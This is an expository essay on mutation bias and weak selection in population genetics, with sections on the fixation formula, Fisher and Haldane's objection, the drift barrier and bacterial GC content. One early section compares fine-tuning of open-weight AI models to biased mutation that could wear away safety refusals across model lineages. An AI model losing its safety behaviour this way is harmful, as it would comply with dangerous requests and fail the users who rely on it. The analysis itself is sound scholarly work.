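# Mutation bias as a directional force in evolution when selection is weak, and what it implies for populations of fine-tuned AI models

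## Mutation, selection, drift and the meaning of bias

Mutation bias is a systematic difference in the rates at which different kinds of heritable change arise. In most organisms, some DNA letters change into certain others more often than they would if all such changes were equally likely. Biologists agree that these biases exist, but for about a century they have argued over whether a bias in mutation can steer evolution or whether mutation only supplies the variation on which natural selection acts. The argument that it can steer evolution is simplest where selection is weak, because little then holds back the changes that mutation produces most often.

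A similar question arises for artificial intelligence. People take a published language model, retrain it for their own purposes and publish the result, which others retrain in turn. If retraining tends to weaken a model's safety behaviour, and a model's values have little effect on whether users choose it, the models in use could become less safe over time even though nobody wants that. Population genetics, the mathematical study of how inherited variants spread, describes fairly exactly the conditions under which this argument works, so the biology comes first.

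### Selection and drift

A mutation is any change in the sequence of an organism's genome. Mutations range from single-letter changes to the loss, insertion, duplication or reversal of stretches millions of letters long (*What is mutation?*, 2019). After a mutation, the population contains two variants, and their shares can change for two different reasons.

The strength of selection is measured by the selection coefficient, s, which is the proportional difference in reproductive success between two variants. If carriers of one variant leave an average of 101 offspring for every 100 left by carriers of the other, s is 0.01.

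The other is drift, which is change by chance. Some individuals happen to leave more offspring than others for reasons unrelated to their genes, and the variants they carry become more common. These chance differences average out more in large populations than in small ones, just as ten coin tosses often give 70% heads but ten thousand almost never do. Without new mutation, one variant eventually spreads to every member of the population, which biologists call fixation.

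How much a population drifts depends on more than the number of individuals in it. If a few parents leave most of the offspring, the next generation is in effect a sample from those few. Sewall Wright, one of the founders of population genetics, accounted for this in 1931 by introducing the effective population size, N, as *The Importance of Effective Population Size in Conservation and Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) recounts. N is the size of an idealised population that drifts as much as the real one, where each generation of the idealised population is drawn at random from the one before. In an example from *Population Size in Evolutionary Biology Is More Than the Effective Size* (2024), a real population of a thousand may drift as much as an idealised population of a hundred. The idea is not specific to genes, and *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (2022) applies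 it to traits that people pass on by culture.

In 1962 the geneticist Motoo Kimura worked out how selection and drift combine. Take a haploid population, meaning one whose members carry a single copy of each gene, as bacteria do. A variant that starts with a share p of the population reaches fixation with probability

P = (1 − e^(−2Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

When s is zero, this formula reduces to p, so a variant with no advantage has a chance equal to its present share. *Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance*, a simulation of evolving enzymes, uses the formula with p set at one half. With that starting share, a variant with an advantage of s = 0.0001, or one extra offspring in ten thousand, has a 52.5% chance of taking over a population of N = 1,000. In the other 47.5% of cases, the worse variant takes over. In a population of N = 100,000,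 the better variant wins more than 99.99% of the time.

The advantage is identical in the two populations, but the outcome differs because it depends on the product of N and s. A population of 100 with an advantage of 0.001 would also give 52.5%. Johri, Pouyet and Charlesworth (2026), in *The rights and wrongs of rescaling in population genetics simulations*, trace this principle to work by the geneticist Alan Robertson. Researchers use it to save computing time by simulating a small population in place of a large one and strengthening selection to match. This fails when the strengthened coefficient is no longer small. Johri and colleagues point out, for example, that multiplying a 10% disadvantage by a hundred gives a meaningless value.

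This product is called scaled selection, written S, and equals 2Ns in a haploid population. In the example, S is 0.2 in the small population and 20 in the large one. Selection counts as weak when S is about 1 or less. When S is exactly 1 and two variants start at equal frequency, the better one takes over the population 62% of the time. Because S depends on both population size and the size of the advantage, the same advantage can be under weak selection in a small population and strong selection in a large one.

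A new mutation starts as a single copy, far rarer than its rival. Even in the population of 100,000, where selection is strong by this measure, a single copy with the advantage of 0.0001 has only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of fixation, compared with 1 in 100,000 for a copy with no advantage. Chance eliminates nearly all helpful mutations soon after they arise, which is one reason the rate at which they arise might matter. Biologists have proposed more than one account of how it matters. The same mutation may recur until it has shifted the whole population, or the variant more likely to arise may appear and spread before its rivals do.

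### Two senses of "random"

Biologists routinely describe mutation as random, and anyone who takes the word at face value may conclude that mutation cannot have a direction. The word has two senses here, and Alsalamah (2026), in *Bacterial mutation dynamics emerging insights into virulence evolution and drug resistance*, notes that people often run them together. In the first sense, mutations occur without regard to what the organism needs. The philosopher Elliott Sober, whom Wagner (2012) quotes, puts it as a denial that mutations arise because they would be beneficial. In the second sense, all mutations are equally likely. The first broadly holds and the second is false. Darwin himself was uneasy with the vocabulary. He called "chance" a "wholly incorrect expression" that served to acknowledge ignorance of the causes, in a passage reproduced in *What is mutation?*

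The classic evidence for the first sense comes from bacteria. In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück grew separate cultures of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* and spread them on plates containing a virus that kills it. A few cells survived and founded resistant colonies. If contact with the virus had caused the resistance, every culture should have produced a similar small number of survivors. If resistance arose by accident during the earlier growth, a culture in which it arose early would contain many resistant cells, while most cultures would contain few or none. The counts varied widely, as the second hypothesis predicts. Joshua and Esther Lederberg confirmed the result in 1952. They stamped copies of whole plates of colonies and showed that resistant mutants already existed among bacteria that had never been exposed to the agent they resisted.

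In 1988 John Cairns and colleagues repeated the 1943 experiment and argued that bacteria could, after all, produce the mutations they needed. According to Merlin (2010), in *Evolutionary Chance Mutation*, their supporters never found a compelling demonstration, and critics found other mechanisms that explained the apparent cases. Merlin's hardest case involves *E. coli* with a broken gene for making leucine, a nutrient. When experimenters starve these bacteria of leucine, the mutation rate rises in the stretch of DNA where a repair would save them. Merlin explains this as a by-product of starvation switching on the leucine genes, which exposes single strands of DNA that mutate easily. For Merlin, a directed mutation must be more likely in environments where it helps than where it does not, and clearly more likely than the harmful or useless mutations that could occur in the same environment.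 The starvation response does not meet the second condition.

That demanding definition settles part of the question by stipulation. Eva Jablonka and Marion Lamb, biologists who looked at the same response, call such mutations non-random because they occur when and where the cell needs them. The two sides differ little over what happens in the cell, and neither side claims that the bacterium chooses the right DNA letter.

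A more recent challenge comes from *Mutation bias reflects natural selection in Arabidopsis thaliana* (Monroe and colleagues, 2022), which surveyed new mutations in a small flowering plant and reported that they were half as frequent inside genes and two-thirds less frequent in essential genes. If so, mutation would be rarest where it does most harm. Later work has cast doubt on the finding. *Mutation bias and adaptation in bacteria* (2023) summarises the work of critics who traced many of the recorded mutations to sequencing errors, though Monroe and colleagues maintain that the pattern remains after correcting for them. Charlesworth and Jensen (2022), in *Population Genetic Considerations Regarding Evidence for Biased Mutation Rates in Arabidopsis thaliana*, showed that some of the supporting evidence, from natural plant populations, could arise simply because selection removes harmful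 mutations after they occur.

*The importance of genes does not predict their mutation rate* (Radrizzani and Hurst, 2026) is the newest test. Radrizzani and Hurst assembled more than 3,500 mutations from *E. coli*, together with data from yeast, and controlled for several other features that affect how often a gene mutates. Genes for essential or abundant proteins did not mutate less in either species. Heavily transcribed genes in *E. coli* may have a slightly lower rate, but the yeast data do not show this pattern. They did not retest the plant, so the original claim could in principle still hold there, but it now looks doubtful as a general rule about living things.

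The same study is good evidence against the second sense of "random". Radrizzani and Hurst found that a letter's chance of mutating depends heavily on its two neighbours and differs about tenfold between the most and least mutable sets of three. Geneticists had already seen mutation rates vary greatly between genes from the 1920s on, according to Merlin, and the founders of mid-century evolutionary theory who called mutation random knew this.

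### Transitions and transversions

The standard example of mutation bias involves two kinds of change in DNA bases, transitions and transversions. The bases A and G are purines, which have a double ring, while C and T are pyrimidines, which have a single ring. A transition is a change within a class, such as A to G, and a transversion is a change from one class to the other, such as A to C. Each base can undergo one transition and two transversions, so if all changes were equally likely, a third of single-base mutations would be transitions.

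Measuring the real share of transitions requires counting mutations before selection acts on them. Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025), in *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations*, did this by making drift much stronger than selection. They kept 98 separate lines of *E. coli* on plates, and every day they picked one colony by its position and used it alone to start the next plate. A colony grows from roughly one cell, so each line's population shrank to about one cell every day, and all but the most damaging mutations could persist regardless of their effect. Some lines ran for 85 days and others for 300. The team sequenced the survivors and counted 206 transitions and 178 transversions. Transitions made up 54% of the total, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so even the low end of the range is well above a third. Any particular transition was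 a little over twice as likely as any particular transversion.

The figure depends on which DNA repair genes are working. When Sane and colleagues deleted one of these genes, 97% of the single-base mutations were transitions; when they deleted another, 98% were transversions. The bias comes from the chemistry of copying errors and from which errors the repair enzymes catch.

### Bias in type and bias in effect

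An excess of transitions is a bias among molecular types, which is distinct from a bias in how mutation affects a trait. Many genes have to work for an eye to form, and a change to any of them is far more likely to impair the animal's sight than to sharpen it, even if all six base changes are equally common. Conversely, a heavy excess of transitions need not push a visible trait in any direction if transitions and transversions have much the same effects on it.

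Sane and colleagues tested whether a molecular bias in mutation also biases its effects on fitness. They took about a hundred single mutations from each of seven *E. coli* strains, the normal one and six with repair genes missing, and recorded how each mutation changed the growth rate. Strains with an excess of transversions had the largest share of beneficial mutations, and strains that exaggerated the normal excess of transitions had up to ten times fewer. This is probably because *E. coli* has been sampling transitions for a long time and has already used up many of the beneficial ones. The team also examined another molecular bias, between changes from G or C to A or T and changes in the opposite direction, but found no difference in effect.

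Mutations can be biased in their effects and still be random in the first sense. Most changes to an eye damage it, whatever the animal needs, because there are more ways to damage an eye than to improve it. Damage to a trait does not always reduce reproductive success, however. A mutation that shrinks the eyes would severely harm a hawk but may make almost no difference to an animal that lives in the dark. When most mutations push a trait in one direction and selection on that trait is weak, the trait might be expected to move in that direction.

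### Models that descend from models

This second kind of bias, in effects on a trait, has a plausible counterpart among AI models. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The developer of an open-weight model publishes those numbers, so anyone can download, run and change the model. People usually change it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to suit it to a task, a language or a style. A derivative is a model made by modifying an existing one, and a lineage is a chain of models, each derived from the one before.

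The trait of interest is safety behaviour, chiefly the refusal of dangerous requests. Researchers commonly measure it by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with. This rate can mislead on its own, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score of zero. Researchers therefore also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a computer process.

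In the comparison, fine-tuning stands in for mutation, and people's choice of which models to use and build on stands in for selection. The comparison is imperfect because people fine-tune on purpose, so the change they want is not random in either sense. The side effect on safety, which many of them neither intend nor check, might behave like mutation.

Can biased mutation set the direction in which a population evolves, and if so, how weak must selection be? Could the same happen in a population of AI models, with fine-tuning as the source of the bias?

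## Mutation pressure and how weak selection must be for it to prevail

Biased mutation steers a population most directly by repetition. If one version of a gene keeps mutating into another in many individuals over many generations, the second version becomes more common even if it doesn't benefit its carriers. Biologists call this shift mutation pressure. Around 1930, the founders of population genetics concluded that mutation pressure could almost never overcome selection. Their reasoning holds for very large populations, but in small ones a mutation bias can prevail against selection hundreds of times stronger than they allowed, though it takes just as long.

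### Two versions of a gene

Suppose that a gene comes in two versions, A and B, which work equally well, and that the population is so large that drift is negligible. In each generation a small fraction u of the A copies mutate into B, and a small fraction v of the B copies mutate back. If B makes up a share p of the population, its share changes in one generation by

u(1 − p) − vp.

While B is rare, there are many A copies to convert and few B copies to lose, so B gains. As B becomes common, the gains shrink and the losses grow, until they cancel at

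p = u / (u + v).

If u is one in a million and v is one in ten million, B settles at ten elevenths of the population, or about 91%. It never reaches 100%, because the more B copies there are, the more of them mutate back. A population that started with only B would fall to the same 91%.

Only the ratio of the two rates matters for where the population ends up. How fast it gets there depends on their sum. Each generation removes a fraction u + v of the remaining distance to the equilibrium, so the distance halves every

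ln 2 / (u + v)

generations. With the rates above, that is about 630,000 generations. A population that began with no B at all would be 0.1% B after a thousand generations and about 45% B after 630,000. Over so long a time, even a disadvantage far too small for anyone to measure can make a difference.

So suppose now that B lowers its carriers' reproductive success by s. Selection removes B at a rate of about sp(1 − p) per generation. The factor p(1 − p) appears because selection needs both versions to be present before it can favour one of them. Mutation still adds u(1 − p). While B is rare, mutation back to A hardly matters, and the two effects balance at

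p = u / s.

If u is one in a million, a 1% disadvantage keeps B at one individual in ten thousand, and a 0.1% disadvantage keeps it at one in a thousand. Even at s = 0.00001, B reaches only about 10% of the population, instead of the 91% it would reach without selection. For B to stay in the majority, s has to be below about 1.8 in a million. In a very large population, then, even very weak selection overrides mutation pressure, because it only has to be a few times stronger than the tiny mutation rate.

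### The objection of Fisher and Haldane

Ronald Fisher and J. B. S. Haldane, who founded population genetics with Sewall Wright, used this balance to argue against several theories of evolution. Some biologists held, with Lamarck, that an animal's habits or strivings produce mutations in a useful direction. Others thought that the environment dictates which mutations occur, or that each species has an inner tendency to vary along a set line, an idea called orthogenesis. Fisher pointed out in 1930 that all these theories need the direction of mutation to govern the direction of evolution. If it cannot, they all fail, whether or not any of the proposed causes of mutation exists.

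Darwin's generation had a reason to take such theories seriously. If offspring blended their parents' characters, variation would disappear within a few generations, and mutation would have to be extremely frequent to replace it. But Mendel's genes pass intact from parent to offspring, so variation persists and mutation can be rare. The objection starts from this rarity. Fisher estimated that a given mutation in fruit flies seldom appears in more than one individual in 100,000. Haldane (1932), in *The Causes of Evolution*, put the usual rate below one in a million and knew of none as high as one in a thousand. At Fisher's rate, mutation would need something like 100,000 generations to change a species appreciably even if nothing opposed it, whereas a 1% selective advantage would need about a hundred.

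The second premise is that selection opposes mutation pressure. Most of the mutations that geneticists had seen in fruit flies were plainly harmful, and the largest class was lethal, so Fisher thought that a species whose evolution followed its mutations would have very poor prospects. Even weak selection can keep a variant rare. By the formula above, a variant that arises in one individual in 100,000 and carries a 1% disadvantage settles at one in a thousand, though detecting a disadvantage that small would take an enormous experiment. In organisms with two copies of each gene, the exact balance depends on whether one copy of the variant is enough to show its effect. Haldane concluded that in either case the new type stays rare unless its disadvantage is about as small as the mutation rate.

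Haldane also looked for the highest mutation rates he could find. Hermann Muller had used X-rays to make mutation 150 times more frequent than normal. Haldane calculated that even at that rate, a disadvantage of one in two thousand would have kept any new variant that has an effect only in two copies quite rare. In a 1933 paper, reprinted in his *Selected genetic papers* (1990), he discussed other experiments that had raised the rate by heating fruit-fly larvae. The heat killed many of the larvae and sterilised many more, and he thought that such conditions in nature were more likely to wipe out a species than to push it in a particular direction. He allowed that high mutation rates might occasionally have outweighed selection, but he thought that such events must have been rare.

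Both men relied on a third premise, that populations are large. Haldane credited Fisher with showing that selection becomes ineffective only when its coefficient falls below one divided by the population size, and inferred that an average advantage of one in a million would be "quite effective in most species".

Haldane concluded that an internal cause acting too slowly for any experiment to reveal could, even over millions of generations, produce at most characters that make practically no difference to survival. Ordinary experiments would reveal any cause that altered a large part of the population in each generation. If the cause altered only a few individuals, very mild selection would stop the new character from spreading.

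Fisher made the same concession. He accepted that a useless organ could dwindle through successive mutations once selection no longer maintained it. He thought this was the only progressive change that mutation alone could cause, and he doubted that anyone could show a particular organ to be entirely useless. In the 1933 paper, Haldane treated the loss of useless organs as the main case in which mutation is a primary cause of evolution. He added a second case, equally fit variants, whose frequencies would depend on how often each mutates into the other. He gave a possible example, an English land snail whose proportions of banded and unbanded shells had barely changed in several thousand years.

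The objection shows only that recurrent mutation cannot convert a large population to a version of a gene when selection against that version is much stronger than the mutation rate. The arithmetic is sound, and even a leading critic, Stoltzfus (2018), accepts it in *Understanding bias in the introduction of variation as an evolutionary cause*. He complains that biologists took it to settle much more. Fisher had written that mutation could dominate only at "rates immensely greater than those which are known to occur", and that the whole group of rival theories must therefore be set aside. Stoltzfus says that Julian Huxley, George Gaylord Simpson, Ernst Mayr and other architects of mid-century evolutionary theory repeated the argument as a general reason to deny that mutation can direct evolution. The historian William Provine counted it among the vital contributions of population genetics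 to that theory's success, because it seemed to eliminate the rival theories. In 1985 John Maynard Smith and colleagues, in a widely cited article on how development limits variation, wrote that the position deserved re-examination, but did not re-examine it.

Stoltzfus argues that the objection treats mutation only as a pressure on variant frequencies and leaves out a separate mechanism, the effect of which variant arrives first. Even if mutation acts only as a pressure, the objection is weaker in its third premise, which is about population size. By Haldane's own rule, selection has little effect when the disadvantage s is smaller than one divided by the population size. This exception is negligible in a population of a billion, but in a population of a thousand it covers every disadvantage smaller than 0.1%.

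### When the population is small

If mutation in a haploid population of effective size N is so rare that each new variant either dies out or takes over before the next one appears, the population consists entirely of variant A or entirely of variant B nearly all the time, and occasionally switches between the two. *A nearly-neutral biallelic Moran model with biased mutation* (2020) uses a similar simplification, which is a good approximation when mutation is rare relative to the size of the population.

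For the population to switch from A to B, a B copy has to arise, which happens Nu times per generation on average. That single copy then has to drift all the way to fixation although selection is against it. Kimura's formula gives the chance that it succeeds, with 1/N as the starting share. When s is small, the population switches at these rates per generation:

from A to B: Nu × 2s / (e^S − 1)

from B to A: Nv × 2s / (1 − e^(−S)),

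where S is scaled selection, 2Ns. The population size multiplies both rates equally, so it has no effect on their ratio except through S. Apart from the mutation rates, the two lines differ only in the chance of fixation, and a new copy of A is e^S times as likely to reach fixation as a new copy of B. When S is 1, for example, a B copy has 58% of the chance it would have without selection, and an A copy has 158%. The second figure is about 2.7 times the first, and 2.7 is e^1.

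In the long run the population must switch equally often in each direction, since it cannot leave B more often than it enters it. The share of time that it spends as B, multiplied by the rate of leaving B, therefore equals the share of time that it spends as A, multiplied by the rate of leaving A. Solving for B gives

share of B = u / (u + v·e^S).

This is also the share of B at any moment across many similar places in the genome. Wen-Hsiung Li in 1987 and Michael Bulmer in 1991 used the model to explain which codons organisms use. Codons are the three-letter units of DNA that each specify one building block of a protein. Several codons often specify the same building block, and swapping one for another has almost no effect on a cell's fitness, so codon use is a natural place to look for very weak selection. Lynch and Menor (2025), in *The divergence of mean phenotypes under persistent Gaussian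 selection*, treat the formula as the two-state case of a more general one.

When S is zero, the formula again gives u / (u + v) as the average over many sites, although the process differs. In the very large population, new mutants shift the proportions slightly every generation. In the small one, almost nothing changes most of the time, but occasionally a single mutant copy spreads by chance to the whole population.

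The table gives the long-run share of B, the version that mutation favours and selection disfavours. In the middle column, mutation produces B three times as readily as it produces A.

| Scaled selection S against B | No bias (u = v) | Threefold bias | Tenfold bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% | 91% |
| 1 | 27% | 52% | 79% |
| 2 | 12% | 29% | 58% |
| 4 | 2% | 5% | 15% |

B holds the majority as long as v·e^S is smaller than u, in other words as long as

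S < ln(u/v).

For a threefold bias the limit is 1.1, for a tenfold bias 2.3 and for a hundredfold bias 4.6. The limit rises slowly because the bias enters the formula as a multiplier while selection enters as an exponent. To offset an S of 10, mutation would have to favour B about 22,000 to 1. An ordinary mutation bias can therefore prevail only where selection is weak, with S around 1 or a little above.

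With s = 0.0001, for example, a threefold mutation bias toward B leaves B at 71% of sites in a population of 1,000, but at only about one site in 160 million in a population of 100,000. B falls below half of sites when the population exceeds roughly 5,500.

In Fisher and Haldane's argument, selection has to be stronger than the mutation rate to prevail. In the small population, the threshold doesn't depend on the absolute mutation rate, and selection has to be stronger than drift by a margin that depends on the mutation bias. For a population of 1,000 and a threefold bias, B prevails against any disadvantage below 0.00055. If u is one in a million, that limit is 550 times the mutation rate, whereas Haldane's rule would put it at about the mutation rate itself. Both calculations are correct, but the switching model stops applying once a population is so large that several mutants are usually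 present at the same time, and Fisher and Haldane's balance of u/s then applies instead.

A small population does not speed up the process, however, because mutation supplies the changes and so limits the rate. With u at one in a million and a threefold bias, sites under no selection take about 520,000 generations to cover half the distance to their equilibrium, and sites at the tipping point of S = 1.1 take about 630,000. The formula assumes that N, s and both mutation rates stay constant throughout, and few real populations can have met that condition for so long. The equilibrium is therefore better read as the direction in which a population is heading than as a state it has reached.

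### Traits that depend on many genes

A trait such as body size or enzyme activity depends on many sites in the genome, and selection often favours an intermediate value. Selection then acts on the trait as a whole and affects each site only indirectly.

Lynch and Menor model this with L sites, each of which either adds one unit to the trait (a plus site) or adds nothing (a minus site). An individual's trait value z is its number of plus sites. Fitness is highest at an optimum and falls away on both sides along a bell curve,

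fitness = e^(−s(z − optimum)²),

so that being one unit away from the optimum costs about s. Suppose that mutation turns plus into minus three times as readily as minus into plus. Without selection, a quarter of the sites would end up plus. With a thousand sites the trait would therefore average 250, and the optimum might lie at 500.

The disadvantage of a minus site is no longer fixed, because it depends on where the trait stands. When the trait is at its optimum, one unit more or less hardly matters, so there is almost no resistance to the mutation bias and the trait starts to sink. The further it sinks, the more each lost unit costs. At a distance d below the optimum, losing one more unit costs about 2sd, which makes the scaled selection on each site about 4Nsd. The trait stops sinking when this matches the mutation bias. If the sites recombine freely, so that selection can act on each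 one separately, the two-state formula says when that happens: scaled selection on each site must be roughly the logarithm of the bias, or 1.1 in this example. The trait therefore settles below its optimum by about

d = ln(bias) / 4Ns,

as long as d is small compared with the number of sites. The geneticist Brian Charlesworth derived an expression for this displacement in 2013, which Lynch and Menor use as a benchmark. A decade earlier Waxman and Peck, in *The anomalous effects of biased mutation*, had allowed mutations to change a trait in one direction on average, which most previous models had not, and had likewise found that the bias moves the trait's equilibrium.

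The displacement is usually small. In a population of 10,000 where a one-unit departure from the optimum reduces fitness by one part in a million, the scaled selection on a single site near the optimum is only 0.02, so the site looks neutral on its own. Yet the trait settles fewer than thirty units below its optimum of 500, whereas the two-state formula would leave three quarters of such sites minus and put the trait near 250. Each site is nearly free to change on its own, but if all the sites change in the same direction, the trait moves far enough for selection to act on every one of them.

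A mutation bias can therefore carry a trait most of the way to where mutation alone would take it only if selection is weak on the trait as a whole, not just on each gene. In Lynch and Menor's equations, the average trait value is a weighted mean of the optimum and the value that mutation alone would produce. The weight on the optimum grows with N, s and the number of sites. In the example, the population would have to shrink to about 1,300 before the mutation bias moved the trait halfway from the optimum to the value under mutation alone, a shift of 125 units.

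Mutation bias has more influence on genes that do not recombine. In an asexual population, two helpful mutations that arise in different individuals cannot end up in the same descendant, so the lineages that carry them compete and one is lost. Lynch and Menor simulated populations of between ten thousand and two hundred million individuals, with blocks of 10 to 10,000 sites inherited as a unit, and accounted for this competition by reducing the effective population size. When mutation was biased and the block was large, selection could act as if the population were a tenth of its real size, and in extreme cases a thousandth. Traits that depended on the largest blocks lay ten to a hundred times further from the optimum than the formula for freely recombining genes predicts. Estimating effective size in the usual way, from the amount of harmless variation in a population, would miss most of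 this effect, because in the simulations that estimate rarely fell below a quarter of the real population size.

In very large populations the displacement comes instead from the u/s balance that Fisher and Haldane described. Only a tiny share of individuals carries the harmful version at any one site, but these shares add up across sites. If the harmful version reduces its carriers' fitness by s at every site, the average individual carries about Lu/s harmful versions across L sites. With 10,000 sites, a mutation rate of one in ten million and a disadvantage of 0.1%, only one individual in ten thousand is affected at a given site, but individuals carry one harmful version on average. This load is small, and increasing the population size further does not remove it.

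### The drift barrier

For some traits, the best value lies at the end of the range. For example, an enzyme that copies DNA more accurately is generally better, and the ideal in the model would be a plus at every site. Near that end, almost every mutation is harmful because there are hardly any minus sites left to improve. The overall effect of mutation is therefore biased toward minus even if the rates of mutation from plus to minus and back are identical, just as there are more ways to damage an eye than to improve it.

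Selection improves such a trait until the remaining possible improvements are too small for selection to overcome drift. At that point, the harmful mutations that spread through the population balance the helpful ones, and the trait stops improving short of perfection. Michael Lynch calls this limit the drift barrier. In Lynch and Menor's approximation for equal mutation rates, the trait falls short of the ideal by about 1/(2Ns) units, where N is the effective population size after allowing for competition between linked mutations, so halving N would double the shortfall.

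They also ran the simulation with mutation from plus to minus three times as frequent as the reverse. This made almost no difference, except where Ns was far below 1. The shortfall depended mainly on Ns and the number of sites, and could be ten to a hundred times as large as for a trait whose optimum lies in the middle of the range. For traits like the simulated one, population size matters much more than a moderate bias in mutation rates, because there are already so many more ways to get worse than to get better that a threefold difference in the rates adds little.

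Real sites differ in how much they affect fitness, which makes the barrier gradual. In another simulation, Lynch and Menor combined 33 sites with a selection coefficient of 0.001, 333 sites with 0.0001 and 3,333 sites with 0.00001. In small populations, selection could maintain only the first group. Each tenfold increase in population size allowed selection to maintain roughly one more group, so the trait kept improving as population size grew over several orders of magnitude. If selection favours the same trait equally in all living species, the trait should therefore work better in those with larger effective populations. *Evolutionary Population Genetics*, a textbook chapter by Lynch, sets out when such gradients should appear and argues that many features of cells are better explained by the limits of selection than by all-powerful selection.

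Lynch first applied the idea to the mutation rate itself. Most changes to the enzymes that copy and repair DNA make them less accurate, and selection can improve accuracy only while the benefit of a further improvement is large enough to outweigh drift. Species with large effective populations should therefore have lower mutation rates. According to Lynch and Menor, the mutation rate per site across the tree of life falls by a factor of nearly six for every tenfold increase in effective population size. This fits the prediction, but part of the pattern may be an artefact. Biologists commonly estimate effective size by dividing a species' harmless genetic variation by its mutation rate, so a low mutation rate tends to produce a high estimate.

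Evidence from yeast also counts against the view that the mutation rate always sits at the barrier. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* presents an analysis in which a laboratory strain's rate was not as low as selection could have made it. A second test compares seven natural strains with 44 laboratory lines that had accumulated mutations. If drift alone governed the mutation rate, the variance in rate among the natural strains should be about 4N times the variance that new mutations add in each generation. Selection for an intermediate rate would make that ratio smaller. If selection does hold the yeast rate at an intermediate value, the rate is above the lowest possible value because the optimum is, so a trait's imperfection does not by itself show that selection on it was too weak.

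## Genomes and organs that selection barely maintains

The two-state model predicts that mutation bias determines the outcome wherever scaled selection is around 1 or less. Biologists accept this most readily for the make-up of genomes. Stoltzfus, in *A new evolutionary cause, and some implications*, calls a broad role for mutation bias in codon usage and genome structure uncontroversial, though how much of the pattern it explains is less settled. The best-known lost organ is the eye of the cavefish, and there the evidence points at least partly to selection.

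### The letters of the genome

In double-stranded DNA, G pairs with C and A pairs with T, so a genome's composition can be described by its GC content, the share of pairs that consist of G and C. Among bacteria, GC content ranges from 17% to 75% (Rocha and Feil, 2010, *Mutational Patterns Cannot Explain Genome Composition*). In 1962 Noboru Sueoka proposed that these differences come from mutation. In his account, G and C mutate into A and T more often than the reverse in some species and less often in others, and each genome's GC content settles where mutations in the two directions are equally frequent. Ernst Freese had the same idea independently.

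Evidence from codons seemed to support Sueoka. The third letter of a codon can often change without altering the protein, whereas a change to the second letter always alters it. When Muto and Osawa compared bacteria, GC content varied most at third letters and least at second letters. This is the pattern to expect if mutation is responsible, because selection on proteins is weakest at the third letter. A species' GC content therefore largely determines which codons it uses. Biologists still generally attribute differences in codon use between species to mutation, as *Elucidation of Codon Usage Signatures across the Domains of Life* recounts. They often attribute differences between genes of one species to selection, because the most active genes favour codons that the cell translates quickly or accurately.

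If Sueoka was right, mutation in GC-rich bacteria must run towards G and C. Hershberg and Petrov (2010), in *Evidence That Mutation Is Universally Biased towards AT in Bacteria*, tested this on the bacteria that cause anthrax, typhoid, plague, glanders and tuberculosis. Within each group, even the most different pair of strains averages at most one difference for every two genes. Selection has had little time to act on such recent differences, and the populations are probably small as well. To check that selection was weak, Hershberg and Petrov calculated the ratio of protein-altering changes to silent changes, counting each per available site. Without selection the ratio would be 1. It was between 0.45 and 0.64 in the five groups, compared with about 0.05 among strains of *E. coli*.

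They then inferred the original letter at each difference, usually by comparison with a related species. At silent sites in the tuberculosis group, 103 changes had gone from G or C to A or T, and only 18 the other way. If the genome's composition had settled under mutation alone, the two numbers would be equal. The excess is partly because 80% of these sites are G or C, so there are more of them to mutate. Allowing for that, a G or C is still about 1.4 times as likely to change as an A or T, and mutation alone would eventually bring GC content at these sites down to 42%. In the typhoid bacterium the counts were 570 and 79, and the predicted GC content was 19%, against an actual 62%. In all five groups, mutation alone would produce a genome that is less than half GC. Only the anthrax bacterium, already poor in G and C, was close to its predicted composition.

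The most common mutation in every group was a transition from a G–C pair to an A–T pair. Hershberg and Petrov suspect this is because C readily loses its amino group and is then copied as T.

Later measurements contradict the word "universally" in Hershberg and Petrov's title. Long, Sung, Kucukyildirim and colleagues (2018), in *Evolutionary determinants of genome-wide nucleotide composition*, used direct counts of new mutations in 37 species, mostly from laboratory lines that the experimenters repeatedly reduced to a single cell. Mutation usually favoured A and T, but in some single-celled species it favoured G and C. Those species also tended to have more GC in their genomes, even at sites where any change alters a protein. Hershberg and Petrov had found no such correlation, but they compared only five groups, so the larger sample deserves more weight. Sueoka was therefore right that mutation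 shapes composition but wrong that it does so alone, because nearly all the genomes contained as much GC as mutation predicts or substantially more. The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* is an extreme case. Its genome is about 69% GC, yet *Mutation Rate and Effective Population Size of the Model Cooperative Bacterium* reports that only about 31% of new mutations go towards G or C.

### What keeps GC content up

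The opposing force need not be strong. The two-state formula gives an S of about 1.7 in favour of G and C for the gap at silent sites in the tuberculosis group, and about 2 for the gap in the typhoid bacterium. Long and colleagues found values between 0.5 and 4 in most of their species, a range in which neither mutation nor the opposing force fully determines base composition.

One candidate for this force is natural selection. *Evidence of Selection upon Genomic GC-Content in Bacteria* (Hildebrand, Meyer and Eyre-Walker, 2010) examined silent variation within 149 species. In 69 of the 82 species with higher GC content, more of the variants had arisen by mutation towards A and T than towards G and C. If mutation alone set composition, most GC-rich bacteria would have to be losing GC at the same time, which could not have gone on for long. Selection for efficient codons does not explain the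 excess either, because in most species the most active genes use fewer codons ending in G or C than other genes do. The paper concluded that selection favours GC content itself, though nobody knows what the benefit is. Long and colleagues mention DNA stability as a possible benefit, since a G–C pair has three hydrogen bonds and an A–T pair has two.

The other candidate is biased gene conversion. When two similar stretches of DNA from different individuals pair up during recombination, they may carry different letters at the same position. The cell repairs the mismatch by copying one letter over the other, and in many organisms it keeps G or C more often. This bias has the same mathematical form as selection, so a G or C variant spreads as though it were advantageous, even if it has no effect on reproduction or is slightly harmful.

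Hildebrand and colleagues had looked for biased gene conversion and rejected it, because the excess of mutations towards A and T persisted when they removed data with signs of recombination, and species that recombined more did not have more GC. *GC-Content Evolution in Bacterial Genomes* (Lassalle, Périan and colleagues, 2015) objected that species differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to work, and compared genes within each species instead. Of 14 groups with enough recombination to test, 11 had more GC in the genes that recombine.

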